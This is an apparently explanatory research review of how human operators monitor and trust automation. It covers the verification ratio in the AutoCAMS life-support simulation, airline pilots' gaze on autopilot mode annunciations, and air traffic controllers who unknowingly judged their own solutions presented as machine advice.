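The bandwidth is the highest frequency in the signal. A gauge with a bandwidth of 0.05 Hz takes at least 20 seconds to complete a cycle, so it needs a look every 10 seconds. A gauge with a bandwidth of 0.2 Hz needs one every 2.5 seconds. Senders's practised observers looked more often at the faster gauges, although they tended to look at slow gauges more than the rule requires and at fast ones less.

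The rule also shows when a job is impossible. If each look takes one second, five gauges at 0.05 Hz take up 50% of the operator's time. Two more at 0.2 Hz would take up another 80%, so no one could watch all seven properly.

The rule suits signals that fluctuate all the time, but it works badly for rare failures. Automation in good order holds a parameter almost steady, so the bandwidth is close to zero and the rule asks for hardly any looks, right up to the moment a valve jams. The best rate then depends on how often failures happen and what a delay costs. Suppose an operator looks every T seconds, failures occur at random λ times per second, and each lasts until she looks. On average a failure goes unnoticed for T/2 seconds. If a look costs c in lost time for other work, and each second of unnoticed failure costs k, then:

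cost per second = c/T + λkT/2

The expected loss from looking and from unnoticed failures is lowest when an operator looks every T = √(2c/(λk)) seconds, where c is the loss from one look, λ is the average number of failures per second, and k is the loss from each second a failure goes unnoticed. If c and k are equal and failures happen once an hour, she should look about every 85 seconds. If they happen once in 100 hours, she should look about every 14 minutes. But if k is 100 times c, she should look about every 85 seconds even when failures happen once in 100 hours. Two researchers could therefore agree on where an operator looked and disagree about whether she was complacent, because they weighted delay differently.

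Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, worked out a cost function for a flight simulation with one automated task. The best strategy in their model was the same whatever the automation's reliability, whereas the formula above gives fewer looks to more reliable automation. The best strategy evidently depends on the model as well as the costs. When they applied their model to earlier data, they found that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored inefficiently but improved over time. They consider this inconsistent with the idea that complacency caused the poor monitoring.

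### A task with a known list of checks

A research group at the Berlin Institute of Technology found a way to study how operators check an automated aid without first deciding how often they should. The group gave operators an aid that diagnoses faults. An operator can confirm a diagnosis by consulting a short list of readings, so the researchers could measure how much of the list she had consulted.

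The group used AutoCAMS, a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. Its five subsystems control oxygen, nitrogen (which sets the cabin pressure), carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity, and normally run automatically. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) used a version in which nine different malfunctions, such as a leaking valve or a defective sensor, could occur in the oxygen and nitrogen subsystems.

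When a fault occurs, an alarm comes on and the aid displays a diagnosis, for example that an oxygen valve is blocked. The operator can accept the diagnosis and send the matching repair order, or investigate first. The repair takes 60 seconds, during which either the operator or an automated system has to keep the subsystem stable. If the diagnosis was wrong, the alarm stays red and she has to keep controlling the subsystem by hand until she orders the right repair. Meanwhile, she has to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on a communication icon that appears about twice a minute. Complacency tends to appear under competing demands like these.

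The operator must click on a tank level, flow rate or history graph to see it, and it then stays visible for ten seconds. The log therefore records every reading she opens.

### The verification ratio

The researchers analysed each fault to establish which readings an operator needs to confirm the diagnosis and rule out similar faults. They then calculated the share she had opened:

verification ratio = necessary parameters opened ÷ parameters necessary

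Suppose the aid diagnoses a blocked oxygen valve, and confirming the diagnosis takes three readings: the oxygen tank level, the oxygen flow and the oxygen history graph. An operator opens the tank level, the flow and the temperature graph, then sends the repair order. Her ratio is 2/3, or 0.67. The temperature graph does not count because it is irrelevant to the diagnosis. Opening the oxygen history after sending the order would not count either, because it would be too late to affect her decision.

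The simplest faults took two readings to verify, and moderately complex ones took three or four. The most complex took two readings plus two interventions in the system, because two different faults produced the same readings and the operator could tell them apart only by intervening and watching the result. An operator who opened both readings but skipped the interventions would have made two of the four checks, a ratio of 0.5.

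Researchers can calculate the ratio while the aid is still giving correct diagnoses, so they do not have to infer poor checking from a missed failure, which made the older evidence circular. The ratio is less useful for addressing Moray and Inagaki's question of what counts as optimal, because a ratio of 1 means complete checking, which is not always worth the time. In these experiments, however, the instructors had warned participants to check the diagnoses, so a low ratio at least shows that participants did not follow instructions.

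The result also depends on which readings go into the denominator. Manzey and colleagues calculated one ratio for the necessary readings and another for all the relevant ones, which included useful but dispensable information. Over three blocks of work with a reliable aid, participants opened fewer and fewer of the relevant readings but kept opening an average of 93.5% of the necessary ones. They had apparently learned which readings they could do without, although the decline in relevant readings alone looks like growing complacency.

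The average can be high even when many checks are incomplete. If every diagnosis needs three readings and an operator who cuts a check short always skips one, an average of 93.5% means that almost one check in five is incomplete. The skipped reading may be the one that would have exposed the error.

People also checked less as checking became more laborious, completing 97.6% of the necessary steps for the simplest faults and 91.1% for the most complex. For the most complex faults, people whose aid also carried out the repairs completed fewer steps than the others. Most of them opened the readings but tended to skip the interventions, so a score based only on opened displays would not have shown the difference.

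### Learning from the aid's mistakes

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) used the ratio to test a training method in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*. They trained 24 people on the simulation. Some saw the aid give wrong diagnoses during training, while the others were only told that it could fail. In the test, those who had seen the failures checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. When the aid eventually gave a wrong diagnosis, five of the 24 participants (21%) followed it. They had tended to check less than the rest.

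*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports a separate experiment with a different kind of failure, in which the aid stayed silent during two of the ten training faults but diagnosed the other eight correctly. Participants who had experienced these failures later opened about 19 readings a minute while the system seemed healthy, compared with 14 in the group that had only received a warning. When the aid first missed a fault in the test, 18% of them failed to notice, compared with 80% of the other group. By the second miss, the difference had almost disappeared, presumably because the other group had learned the same lesson from the first.

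The training did not make participants check diagnoses more thoroughly. Both groups opened about 60% of the relevant readings, and when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 74% of all participants followed it. The training had taught people to doubt the aid's alarms but not its diagnoses. This is an example of what Lee and See call specificity, and it means that trainers have to demonstrate each kind of failure separately.

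The second experiment that Manzey and colleagues report was larger, with 88 engineering students in four equal groups. Half met a wrong diagnosis at the very start of the session and half did not. The aid then diagnosed either 5 or 20 faults correctly before it gave a wrong diagnosis at the end. Here is how many of the 22 people in each group followed that last diagnosis:

| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
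|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 | 3 |
| Earlier failure | 0 | 2 |

Altogether, 9 of the 44 people who had not seen an earlier failure followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 who had. The researchers report p < 0.03 for this difference, but Fisher's exact test gives about 0.05. Almost all of the benefit came from the short sessions. After 20 correct diagnoses, the groups differed by one person, so the experiment is little evidence that a single early failure still keeps people from following a wrong diagnosis two hours later.

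In the logs of the long sessions, people who had seen an early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for the others. This lead persisted throughout, even as their stated trust in the aid slowly recovered. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude in their review that training cannot prevent *automation bias*, the tendency to let an aid's output replace one's own search for information. The two findings are compatible if experiencing failures reduces this bias without eliminating it.

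### People who checked everything and still followed wrong advice

In all three experiments for which the Berlin group gives a breakdown, some people opened every necessary reading, a verification ratio of 1, and still accepted a wrong diagnosis. Following wrong advice is therefore not simply a result of failing to check it.

| Experiment | Worked with the aid | Followed the wrong diagnosis | Of those, had opened everything needed |
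|---|---|---|---|
| Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey | 23 | 74% | 20% |
| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | 42 | 18 people | 11 people |
| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment | 88 | 11 people | 5 people |

In the first of the two 2012 experiments, 42 students worked with one of three versions of the aid, and another 14 diagnosed every fault without an aid. The aid was right about 18 faults in a row and then wrong about one. Thirteen of the 14 unaided students diagnosed that last fault correctly, so it was not especially difficult. But 18 of the 42 students with an aid accepted its wrong diagnosis, and 11 of those 18 had already opened all the readings that contradicted it.

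The aid still helped overall. Students with the aid correctly diagnosed almost all of the other 18 faults, while those without it correctly diagnosed about 91%. Even including the fault the aid got wrong, the aided students were right about 98% of the time. Whether the aid is worth using depends on how much harm a wrong repair does.

The logs showed that, while the aid was reliable, people who would later accept the wrong diagnosis spent about as long on each reading as those who would later reject it. When the wrong diagnosis came, those who rejected it spent longer on each reading than before, while those who accepted it kept to their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues suspected that the second group had checked the readings without taking in what they said. But people who notice a contradiction naturally stop to study it, so the extra time may have been a result of spotting the error rather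 than what made spotting it possible. Someone who checked quickly could also have noticed the contradiction and dismissed it.

The second experiment was designed to separate these explanations. The simulation stopped as soon as a participant accepted or rejected the final diagnosis. The participant then had to report what the aid had diagnosed, which readings they had opened and how those readings related to one another. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010), an earlier account of the same experiment, adds that all participants had first passed a 45-minute test of diagnosing faults without the aid. Ignorance of the system is therefore unlikely to explain the errors.

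Of the 11 people who followed the wrong diagnosis, six had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly recall what they had seen. Three said the nitrogen flow had been normal when it had been much too low, and the fourth could not say how two crucial readings compared. Only one of the 11 knew the readings contradicted the diagnosis, and he could not give a clear reason for following it anyway. Of the 77 people who rejected the diagnosis, only four failed to recall all the necessary readings they had checked.

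The researchers conclude that people can follow wrong advice after checking too little, looking at the evidence without taking it in, or taking it in and setting it aside. The evidence that people look without taking it in is good but not conclusive. The aid's wrong diagnosis implied a normal nitrogen flow, so the three people who reported one may have seen what they expected to see. Or they may have read the gauge correctly, forgotten the figure, and filled the gap with one that fitted the diagnosis they had just accepted. The questions came moments after the decision, which makes forgetting less likely but doesn't rule it out.

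### What a full score is worth

Across the two 2012 experiments, 16 of the 29 people who followed wrong advice had a ratio of 1 for that diagnosis. A researcher who used the ratio to identify people with well-calibrated trust would have misclassified all 16.

A low ratio is more informative. An operator who never opened the nitrogen flow reading almost certainly did not compare it with the diagnosis, unless she remembered it from before the alarm, when readings were not yet being counted. In the experiment by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, the ratio also gave some indication of who would later accept a wrong diagnosis. Over the first nine faults, all of which the aid diagnosed correctly, people who later caught the wrong diagnosis had opened 89% of the relevant readings on average, compared with 49% for those who later accepted it.

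In the first experiment of 2012, by contrast, the ratio did not distinguish the two groups, probably because almost everyone opened almost everything and the ratio varied too little to explain who caught the error. A plant that trains its operators to open every reading could face the same problem. Its logs would show excellent checking, but its managers could not tell from them who was reading the gauges and who was only clicking on them.

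An eye-tracker could show whether an operator looked at a reading after opening it, but people can look at a display without understanding it. Stopping the task to ask what she saw gives better evidence of whether she understood. However, once an operator knows that the questions are coming, she is likely to start memorizing readings, so the surprise works only once per person. In the second experiment, only five of the 88 participants, who each had two practice sessions, checked everything and still followed the wrong advice.

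## Airline pilots' gaze and their understanding of autopilot modes

In 2007, Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens published an experiment on how well airline pilots keep track of what their autopilot is doing. Twenty experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots each flew for an hour in a full simulator, where the researchers had planted problems in the automation. An eye-tracker recorded where the pilots looked, the simulator recorded what they did, and the researchers questioned them about how the autopilot's modes work. The researchers could therefore tell whether a pilot had looked at an indication and whether the pilot knew what it meant, while the Berlin group could tell from its logs only that an operator had opened a reading.

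### Reading a mode annunciation

An airliner's autopilot and autothrottle have modes that determine what they control and when they will change what they are doing. *Flight mode annunciations* are short text labels that name the active modes for speed, direction and vertical path. They appear along the top of the primary flight display, the screen that also shows attitude, airspeed and altitude.

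Pilots have to treat a mode annunciation much like an advisory, by working out what the aircraft will do next and deciding whether to step in. However, the annunciation contains no recommendation, and it looks the same whether or not the mode suits the flight.

Cranfield University's *How eye tracking technology could improve safety on the flight deck* describes the steps a pilot takes to find out whether the automation is controlling airspeed. The pilot first reads the autothrottle label. If it shows SPD, the autothrottle is controlling the speed. If it shows HOLD, the autothrottle is engaged but is not controlling the speed. The pilot then has to read the pitch label and check that the autopilot is engaged, because the autopilot can also control speed by raising or lowering the nose. A pilot who reads HOLD correctly but takes it to mean "holding the speed" will wrongly believe that the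 autothrottle is controlling airspeed.

The experiment centred on a mode of the vertical navigation function, or VNAV. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, pilots can engage VNAV for help in meeting altitude and speed restrictions at points along the route. In cruise, the mode label should normally read VNAV PTH ("path"), and the aircraft will then begin its descent at the planned point. If the label reads VNAV ALT ("altitude"), the aircraft will stay level until the pilot takes an extra step. Because the aircraft flies level in either mode until the planned point, the altimeter and airspeed do not show which mode is active, and the pilot has to read the label.

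### What the pilots looked at

The simulated flight ran from San Francisco to Los Angeles. Ten of the pilots were captains and ten were first officers, and the second pilot in the cockpit helped run the experiment. Sarter describes the planted events in a later review for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft* (2024). Once in the climb and twice in the descent, the researchers displayed a mode that would not normally appear at that stage, without changing how the aircraft flew. A change of cruise altitude put the automation into VNAV ALT. During the approach, the vertical guidance to the runway disappeared.

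Over the flight, the pilots spent an average of 31% of the time looking at the primary flight display and 25% looking at the map. They spent only 2.5% looking at the mode annunciations, in glances that averaged 0.40 seconds, compared with 0.60 seconds for the other instruments on the same display.

Over an hour, 2.5% is 90 seconds, or about 225 glances of 0.4 seconds each, which is one every 16 seconds. That would be quite frequent if the glances were evenly spread, so the low percentage doesn't necessarily mean neglect. But the average doesn't show whether they were evenly spread, or whether a pilot looked after a mode had changed.

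On each of the three occasions when the researchers displayed a false label, between 10 and 12 pilots looked at the annunciations. Only one pilot, on one occasion, noticed that anything was wrong, though the researchers could judge this only from what pilots said or did. The aircraft kept flying normally, so a pilot who saw an odd label might have waited to see whether it mattered. The VNAV ALT event is better evidence because ignoring that label had a consequence.

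### The descent that did not begin

When the pilots entered the new cruise altitude into the flight computer, the automation switched to VNAV ALT, a mode they had not selected. According to Mumaw and Billman, four of the 20 pilots made sure that VNAV PTH was active before the descent point. Nine of the other 16 fixated the VNAV ALT label but took no action. Many of those whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and did not understand why.

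The other seven pilots did not change the mode and, as far as the published counts show, did not look at it either. If the four who changed it had also looked at it, which seems likely, then 13 pilots looked and only four of them changed it, but an instructor who judged monitoring by gaze alone would have passed all 13.

With only 20 pilots, the proportions are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for four out of 20 runs from about 6% to 44%. But nine cases are enough to show that experienced pilots can look straight at a label and miss its consequence.

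A pilot who is surprised when the aircraft stays level was relying on the automation to start the descent, which it would not do in that mode. This reliance was miscalibrated, but it is not evidence that the pilot trusted the automation too much in general. A pilot who is quite wary of autopilots could make the same mistake by not knowing how VNAV ALT differs from VNAV PTH, and explaining the difference would help that pilot more than advising greater scepticism.

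### Not looking, not noticing and not understanding

A pilot's gaze, actions and answers to questions can together narrow down why the pilot left the aircraft in VNAV ALT. The table applies to pilots who did not change the mode.

| Looked at the label? | Could explain the mode when asked? | Most likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | The pilot did not look |
| Yes | Yes | The pilot looked but did not take in the label, or did not think through what it meant |
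| Yes | No | The pilot did not understand the mode, and may not have noticed it either |
| No | No | The pilot did not look, and looking might not have helped |

If an airline trained the kind of pilot described in the last row to scan the annunciations more often, the gaze data would improve, but the aircraft would still fail to descend.

Mumaw and Billman leave open whether the nine pilots were unaware of the mode or did not know what it did. In the original paper, Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens concluded that failures like this one came from both displays that made the automation's behaviour hard to observe and gaps in the pilots' knowledge of complex modes.

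The knowledge test may overstate what the pilots knew during the flight, because they took it afterward. Some had just watched the aircraft stay level when it should have descended, and may have worked out from that what VNAV ALT does. The debriefings in the Ohio State experiment also showed that knowing something when asked is easier than remembering it unprompted.

An earlier experiment gives more direct evidence of what pilots notice. As Sarter describes it, Diez and colleagues (2001) interrupted five Boeing 777 pilots six times during flights on a desktop simulator and asked them to recall what the instruments had shown. The pilots remembered altitude, airspeed and position fairly accurately. They did much worse on the annunciations, and worst on the different forms of VNAV. Typically they knew that some mode was engaged but could not say which. This is roughly what one would expect if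 pilots glance at the label just to check that it is there.

The pilots in that experiment tended to look 200 to 300 milliseconds longer at the indications they recalled correctly. This is weak evidence that longer looks indicate understanding, because it comes from only five pilots and long looks can also indicate a lack of understanding. In another experiment that Sarter reviews, Dill and Young (2015) found that pilots rarely looked at the annunciations for more than eight seconds, and did so when they seemed unsure what a label meant.

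### Why a fixation is weak evidence of attention

Some of the nine pilots could have looked without noticing because their minds were wandering or they were listening to the radio, two of the reasons Mumaw and Billman give. Casner and Schooler (2015) found that pilots may be able to suppress mind-wandering when they expect a short, important period of monitoring. But cruise is long and quiet, and a small change of altitude gives pilots little reason to expect trouble.

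Expectation may be the most likely reason pilots misread a label like VNAV ALT. People tend to see what they expect, and Mumaw and Billman give the example of Spanair flight 5022, where a visual check of the flaps before take-off failed to reveal the wrong setting. VNAV ALT and VNAV PTH begin with the same four letters. A pilot who expects VNAV PTH could take in only "VNAV" before looking away, and a glance of 0.4 seconds leaves little time to reconsider.

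Conversely, pilots can notice a change through peripheral vision without fixating on it. Mumaw and Billman think peripheral vision works best for changes such as a moving airspeed or altitude scale. It is much less likely to help a pilot distinguish two short text labels, so the absence of a fixation is better evidence that a pilot missed a mode annunciation than that a pilot missed a moving scale.

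Stress can narrow attention further. Mumaw and Billman describe several accidents, including Tatarstan flight 363, in which disoriented pilots kept pushing the nose down while an automatic voice warned of terrain, sometimes for as long as ten seconds. If a pilot can fail to respond to a loud spoken warning, designers can't assume that a more conspicuous label would always solve the problem.

### Adding other evidence to gaze

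Mumaw and Billman's remedy is to collect evidence at several points between the fixation and the outcome. They suggest examining what the crew did and also how the aircraft ended up flying, because several actions may be acceptable. They would also record what the pilots said, ask them about the current situation, and test whether they understand what the indications mean.

Questions during the flight could have distinguished between the explanations for the nine pilots' inaction. One technique is to blank the display briefly and ask the pilot for a current value. The experimenter could have done this shortly before the descent point and asked which vertical mode was active. A pilot who answered "VNAV PATH" would not have taken in the label, while one who answered "VNAV ALT" and still left the mode alone would have noticed the label but probably not known what the mode would do.

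However, the question may lead the pilot to fix a mistake that would otherwise have gone uncorrected, a problem that also arises when operators are asked about trust during a task. The experimenter would learn what the pilot knew but would not see how the event would have turned out without the question. The Berlin group accepted a similar loss when it stopped its simulation at the final diagnosis. One solution is to question some pilots and let others fly without interruption.

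The four pilots who secured VNAV PTH may have known exactly what would happen in VNAV ALT, or they may have restored the usual label before a descent out of habit. Either would have kept this aircraft on its path, but only knowing what the mode does would be much help in an unfamiliar situation. Mumaw and Billman therefore want to test understanding even when a pilot has done the right thing.

### Timing looks from a mode change

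A look matters more if it comes soon after something has changed. In *Mode Monitoring and Call-Outs* (2006), Björklund, Alfredson and Dekker therefore measured how soon pilots looked at the mode annunciations after each mode change. Twelve professional pilots flew from Amsterdam to London in a simulator with Boeing 737 displays. According to Sarter, the flights produced 418 mode changes, of which the pilots caused 247 and the automation 171. Pilots looked at the annunciations within 10 seconds of 47% of the changes and between 10 and 20 seconds after another 13%. They never visually verified the remaining 40%. It made no significant difference whether a pilot or the automation had caused the change.

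These figures are more useful than a dwell time, but some of the looks may have had nothing to do with the mode change. Suppose a pilot glances at the annunciations at random, on average once every 16 seconds, which is the rate worked out above for the 747-400 pilots. The chance of at least one glance in the t seconds after a mode change is then:

1 − e^(−t/16)

This gives 46% for 10 seconds, almost exactly the share that Björklund and colleagues observed, and 71% for 20 seconds, more than they observed. The rate comes from a different aircraft and different pilots, so the match at 10 seconds may be a coincidence. But the calculation does show that a look soon after a mode change is not necessarily a response to it. Researchers can account for this by comparing looks after a mode change with looks during equally long periods when nothing changed.

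### Call-outs and the second pilot

An airline crew has one pilot who flies and another who monitors. In the experiment by Björklund and colleagues, the flying pilot visually verified 56% of mode changes and the monitoring pilot 65%. The overall figure of 60% lies between the two, so the researchers evidently counted each pilot separately. The monitoring pilot alone verified 65% of changes, so the share that neither pilot verified was at most 35%, not the 40% left over from the overall figure.

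The share of mode changes that both pilots missed is the most important number for safety, but it can't be calculated from separate averages for the two pilots because it depends on how far their looks overlapped. If their looks were independent, both would have missed 0.44 × 0.35, or about 15%, of the changes. The share could be zero if they divided the work perfectly, or as high as 35% if they tended to miss the same changes.

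Pilots can also announce a mode change aloud, in a *call-out*, so that the other pilot can learn the mode without looking. Björklund and colleagues found that crews complied poorly with the procedures for monitoring and calling out modes. The aircraft's performance did not seem to suffer, and the crews used other ways of keeping track of the automation.

A pilot who looks at a mode label and then announces it has very probably read it. If the pilot announces it without looking, they may have heard or inferred the change, or may be naming the mode they expected after pressing a button. The call-out doesn't show in either case that the pilot has worked out what the mode will do. Silence is even harder to interpret, because crews in the experiment did not announce many of the mode changes.

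A call-out from one pilot does not show that the other has taken it in. Sarter cites a French study of go-arounds, in which crews break off a landing and climb away. One pilot who was flying the aircraft was busy setting the altitude and heading, and did not notice that it was climbing well past its target of 2,500 feet, even though the other pilot called out that they were passing 3,000.

### Two pilots looking at the same things

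Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, tested how crews divide their attention. Seventeen Boeing 737 crews flew arrivals into London Heathrow in a simulator while both pilots wore eye-tracking glasses. Each pilot did both jobs, flying and monitoring, with and without the autopilot. Jarvis analysed the same 375 seconds of each arrival, using data from 32 of the 34 pilots.

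| Average dwell time in 375 seconds | Flying by hand | Autopilot engaged |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude indicator, flying pilot | 213 s | 48 s |
| Attitude indicator, monitoring pilot | 58 s | 40 s |
| Navigation display, flying pilot | 18 s | 52 s |
| Navigation display, monitoring pilot | 36 s | 50 s |

When the autopilot took over, the flying pilot looked far less at the attitude indicator and more at the navigation display. The monitoring pilot's gaze shifted in the same direction instead of compensating. With the autopilot engaged, the two pilots' dwell times on these instruments did not differ significantly. Jarvis calls this *parallel monitoring* and suggests that it may explain some accidents that investigators have attributed to "inadequate" monitoring, in which both pilots may have been actively monitoring the same place.

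A pilot flying by hand steers by the attitude indicator but no longer needs it for that once the autopilot is engaged, so the fall in the flying pilot's dwell time is not in itself a sign of over-reliance. Jarvis also considers it unrealistic for regulators to advise pilots to monitor the instruments as if flying by hand. The attitude indicator rarely shows anything unexpected while the autopilot is working, so pilots learn to look elsewhere, and resisting that would take constant effort.

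The matching totals only partly support the case for parallel monitoring. With the autopilot engaged, the two pilots' dwell times on the attitude indicator add up to 88 seconds. If they never looked at it at the same moment, someone was watching it for 23% of the time. If all the monitoring pilot's looks coincided with the flying pilot's, someone was watching it for only 13%. Jarvis compared total times, which can't distinguish these cases or show how long the instrument went unwatched. A crew's longest gap would be a better measure of the risk of missing a sudden change. His comparison of six displays also left out the mode annunciations, so it does not show whether both pilots in a crew miss the same mode changes.

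### What later research has added

In her FAA review, Sarter found only five eye-tracking studies with data specifically on how airline pilots monitor automation, the most recent by Dill and Young in 2015. The studies' figures are hard to compare. In Dill and Young's experiment, at least one of the two pilots was looking at the annunciations for about 12% of the flight, nearly five times the average in the 747-400 study. But that figure combines both pilots' gaze, and the flights were all approaches, many with unexpected events.

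Sarter also discusses attempts to tell from the eyes alone whether a person is processing what they look at. Some researchers study *microsaccades*, tiny involuntary eye movements that occur during a fixation and seem to vary with mental workload and visual attention. Measuring them requires a tracker that records around 1,200 samples a second, and researchers have yet to validate the method. For now, Sarter recommends combining gaze data with records of what pilots do and say, as do Mumaw and Billman.

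Zaal, Lombaerts and colleagues followed much of that advice in *Eye-Tracking Analysis from a Flight-Director-Use and Pilot-Monitoring Study*. They synchronized gaze, sound, video and simulator data for 19 first officers, each monitoring a captain who was secretly working with the researchers. In one test, the captain asked for a flap setting at about 190 knots, above its 170-knot limit, and the first officer should have waited for the aircraft to slow down. In another, a speed instruction from air traffic control made it nearly impossible to reach the next waypoint at the required altitude.

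Pilots who handled these tests well appeared to look more at the display with the most relevant information, and to shift between displays as the problem changed. The researchers had made no predictions about this comparison, so it needs repeating. They also measured gaze over each whole test, including any time after the pilot spotted the problem, so some of the extra looking may have resulted from noticing it. For the waypoint tests, success meant saying that the aircraft would not meet the restriction, so a first officer who realized this but kept quiet counted as having missed it.

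## Air traffic controllers and conflict-resolution advisories

En-route air traffic controllers, who handle aircraft between airports, must keep them at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Software can extrapolate the aircraft's paths and warn of a *conflict*, in which two of them would come closer than that. More advanced software also proposes a solution, such as a new heading, speed or altitude for one of the aircraft. The controller can accept the proposal or solve the conflict another way.

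Controllers' reluctance to accept conflict-resolution software has already stopped several attempts to introduce it, so developers have reason to worry about distrust. But an experiment in which controllers unknowingly judged their own solutions suggests that pressing the reject button is much weaker evidence of distrust than it seems.

### Controllers' own solutions, returned as machine advice

*Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017), a doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, describes an experiment from the European project MUFASA. It tested whether controllers would take advice from a machine that solved conflicts exactly as they did. No such machine existed, so the researchers used recordings of the controllers' own work.

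Sixteen controllers from the Shannon control centre in Ireland took part, with an average of two and a half years' experience. In the first week, each worked without advice through sixteen two-minute traffic scenarios, which ran at four times real speed. Every scenario contained one planned conflict and other aircraft to distract from it. The researchers made the sixteen scenarios from four originals, rotating each to make four versions and renaming the waypoints, so the conflict stayed the same but the map looked different. All the aircraft flew at the same altitude, so controllers could change only their headings and speeds. When a controller clicked on an aircraft, a ring around it showed which headings were safe.

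The researchers spent the next two weeks turning the recorded solutions into advisories. In the fourth week the controllers returned and worked through sixteen scenarios with what they believed was an automated aid. In half of the scenarios, the advisory was the controller's own earlier solution to that conflict, and in the other half it was a colleague's, which also worked but might turn the other aircraft or change speed instead of heading. Controllers had fifteen seconds to accept or reject each advisory, and after the scenario they rated their agreement with it from 1 to 100. In the debriefings, controllers said they had not recognized their own solutions.

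| | Own earlier solution | Colleague's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% |
| Average agreement, in standard deviations from the mean | +0.23 | −0.23 |
| Average time to respond | 4.9 s | 5.9 s |
| Average time to accept | 4.4 s | 5.0 s |
| Average time to reject | 6.0 s | 7.2 s |

The differences in acceptance, agreement and overall response time were all statistically significant (p < 0.01). The percentages are safer to use than the counts. The thesis reports 512 advisories, but sixteen controllers with sixteen scenarios each would receive only 256. It also reports that controllers rejected 64 of 256 of their own solutions, while the project page, TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, gives 61. Either way, they rejected about a quarter.

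### Why a rejection is not a measure of distrust

Controllers rejected about a third of the advisories, although all of them would have solved the conflict. They rejected 43% of the advisories that were colleagues' solutions but only 25% of those that were their own. Because they believed that all the advisories came from the same machine, distrust of it can't explain this difference, which must come from what the advisories proposed. Someone who had only the log would see just the overall rejection rate, which looks like under-reliance caused by distrust of the machine.

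Distrust may explain some of the remaining 25%, but other explanations are possible. The researchers had told controllers that an advisory would always solve the conflict, though not necessarily in the best way, and had encouraged them to find solutions they preferred. A controller who rejected a workable heading to look for a better one was doing what the researchers had encouraged. Controllers may also have learned from the first week. Several said the ring display made it easier to use speed changes, which en-route controllers rarely use, so by the fourth week some of them may have thought their earlier solutions were poor.

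Controllers may also simply be inconsistent. A rough calculation shows how inconsistent they would have to be for this to explain all the rejections. Suppose they accept every advisory that matches what they would do today, and treat an old solution they no longer prefer like a colleague's, accepting 56.6% of those. If m is the share of old solutions that still match their preference, then:

m + 0.566 × (1 − m) = 0.75

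This gives m ≈ 0.42, so controllers would have to prefer a different solution more than half the time. If their preference still matched their own solution 80% of the time, inconsistency would lead them to reject only about 9% of their own solutions.

The response times are also hard to interpret as a measure of trust. Kohn and colleagues describe the convention that a person who follows a recommendation quickly probably trusts its source. But controllers accepted their own solutions 0.6 seconds faster than their colleagues', though they thought both came from the same source. A quick acceptance may show only that the advisory matched what the controller already had in mind.

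Controllers accepted 57.0% of advisories in light traffic and 74.6% in heavy traffic, a difference about as large as the effect of receiving their own solution. Westin suggests that busy controllers may not have evaluated the advisories fully, and several controllers said that under high workload they felt "driven" by the display and cut their assessment short. However, agreement ratings also rose in heavy traffic, and the heavy and light scenarios contained different conflicts, so the advice may have been more attractive in the heavy scenarios.

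### Three attempts to explain the rejections

Westin, Borst and Hilburn followed up three possible explanations in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*: inconsistency, a bias against machines, and the display. Fourteen Swedish controllers and trainees met the same conflict four times, disguised as before and mixed with other scenarios. Two aircraft were approaching each other at right angles, a geometry the researchers chose because it has no obvious solution.

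Ten of the fourteen controllers solved the conflict the same way every time, and all fourteen did so at least three times out of four. However, "the same way" could mean any of four patterns, so these figures don't rule out inconsistency as a reason for the rejections. Seven controllers always turned an aircraft to the right, but only three always turned the same aircraft to the right. Westin's later analysis, which includes the original sixteen controllers, similarly found that they were consistent about broad choices, such as whether to send one aircraft in front of the other or behind it, but not about the direction of a turn or its exact angle. An exact replay reproduces all these details. The log does not record whether controllers rejected advice over such details, so it is unclear how many of the rejections inconsistency explains.

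To test for bias against machines, the researchers gave five experienced controllers advice that supposedly came from another controller in one session and from automation in the other. The controllers accepted 19 of 20 advisories, so the record of acceptances could hardly show a difference between the two sources. The only rejected advisory was a controller's own solution, labelled as automation. Acceptance was also a doubtful sign of agreement, since two of the five said afterwards that they had accepted advisories they disagreed with.

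The solutions were identical in both sessions, but when asked to compare the two sources, the controllers slightly favoured the human. This preference was strongest when they judged which source had solved conflicts more as they would have themselves. They were evidently reporting what they expected of people and machines rather than what they had observed.

The final test, with nine trainees, compared two displays. One was the original ring, which showed safe headings at the aircraft's current speed. The other showed the whole range of speeds at once, and trainees who used it solved more conflicts by changing speed. A solution recorded with one display may therefore differ from what the same person would choose with the other. The trainees accepted their own solutions slightly more often than other people's, but the difference was not statistically significant.

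### Watching one's own gaze afterwards

Controllers give instructions to pilots by radio, so thinking aloud while they work would interfere with the job. To find out why a controller rejected an advisory, a researcher could instead use retrospective think-aloud, in which the controller describes her reasoning afterwards.

In *Mapping the Decision-Making Process of Conflict Detection and Resolution in En-Route Control*, Meyer, Boonsong and colleagues tried this method with thirteen controllers from the Malmö control centre, who averaged 17 years' experience. The researchers came from Linköping University and LFV, the Swedish air navigation service. Their simulator warned of conflicts and could display the predicted distance between two aircraft, but it did not propose solutions. The study is therefore evidence about the method rather than about how controllers respond to advisories.

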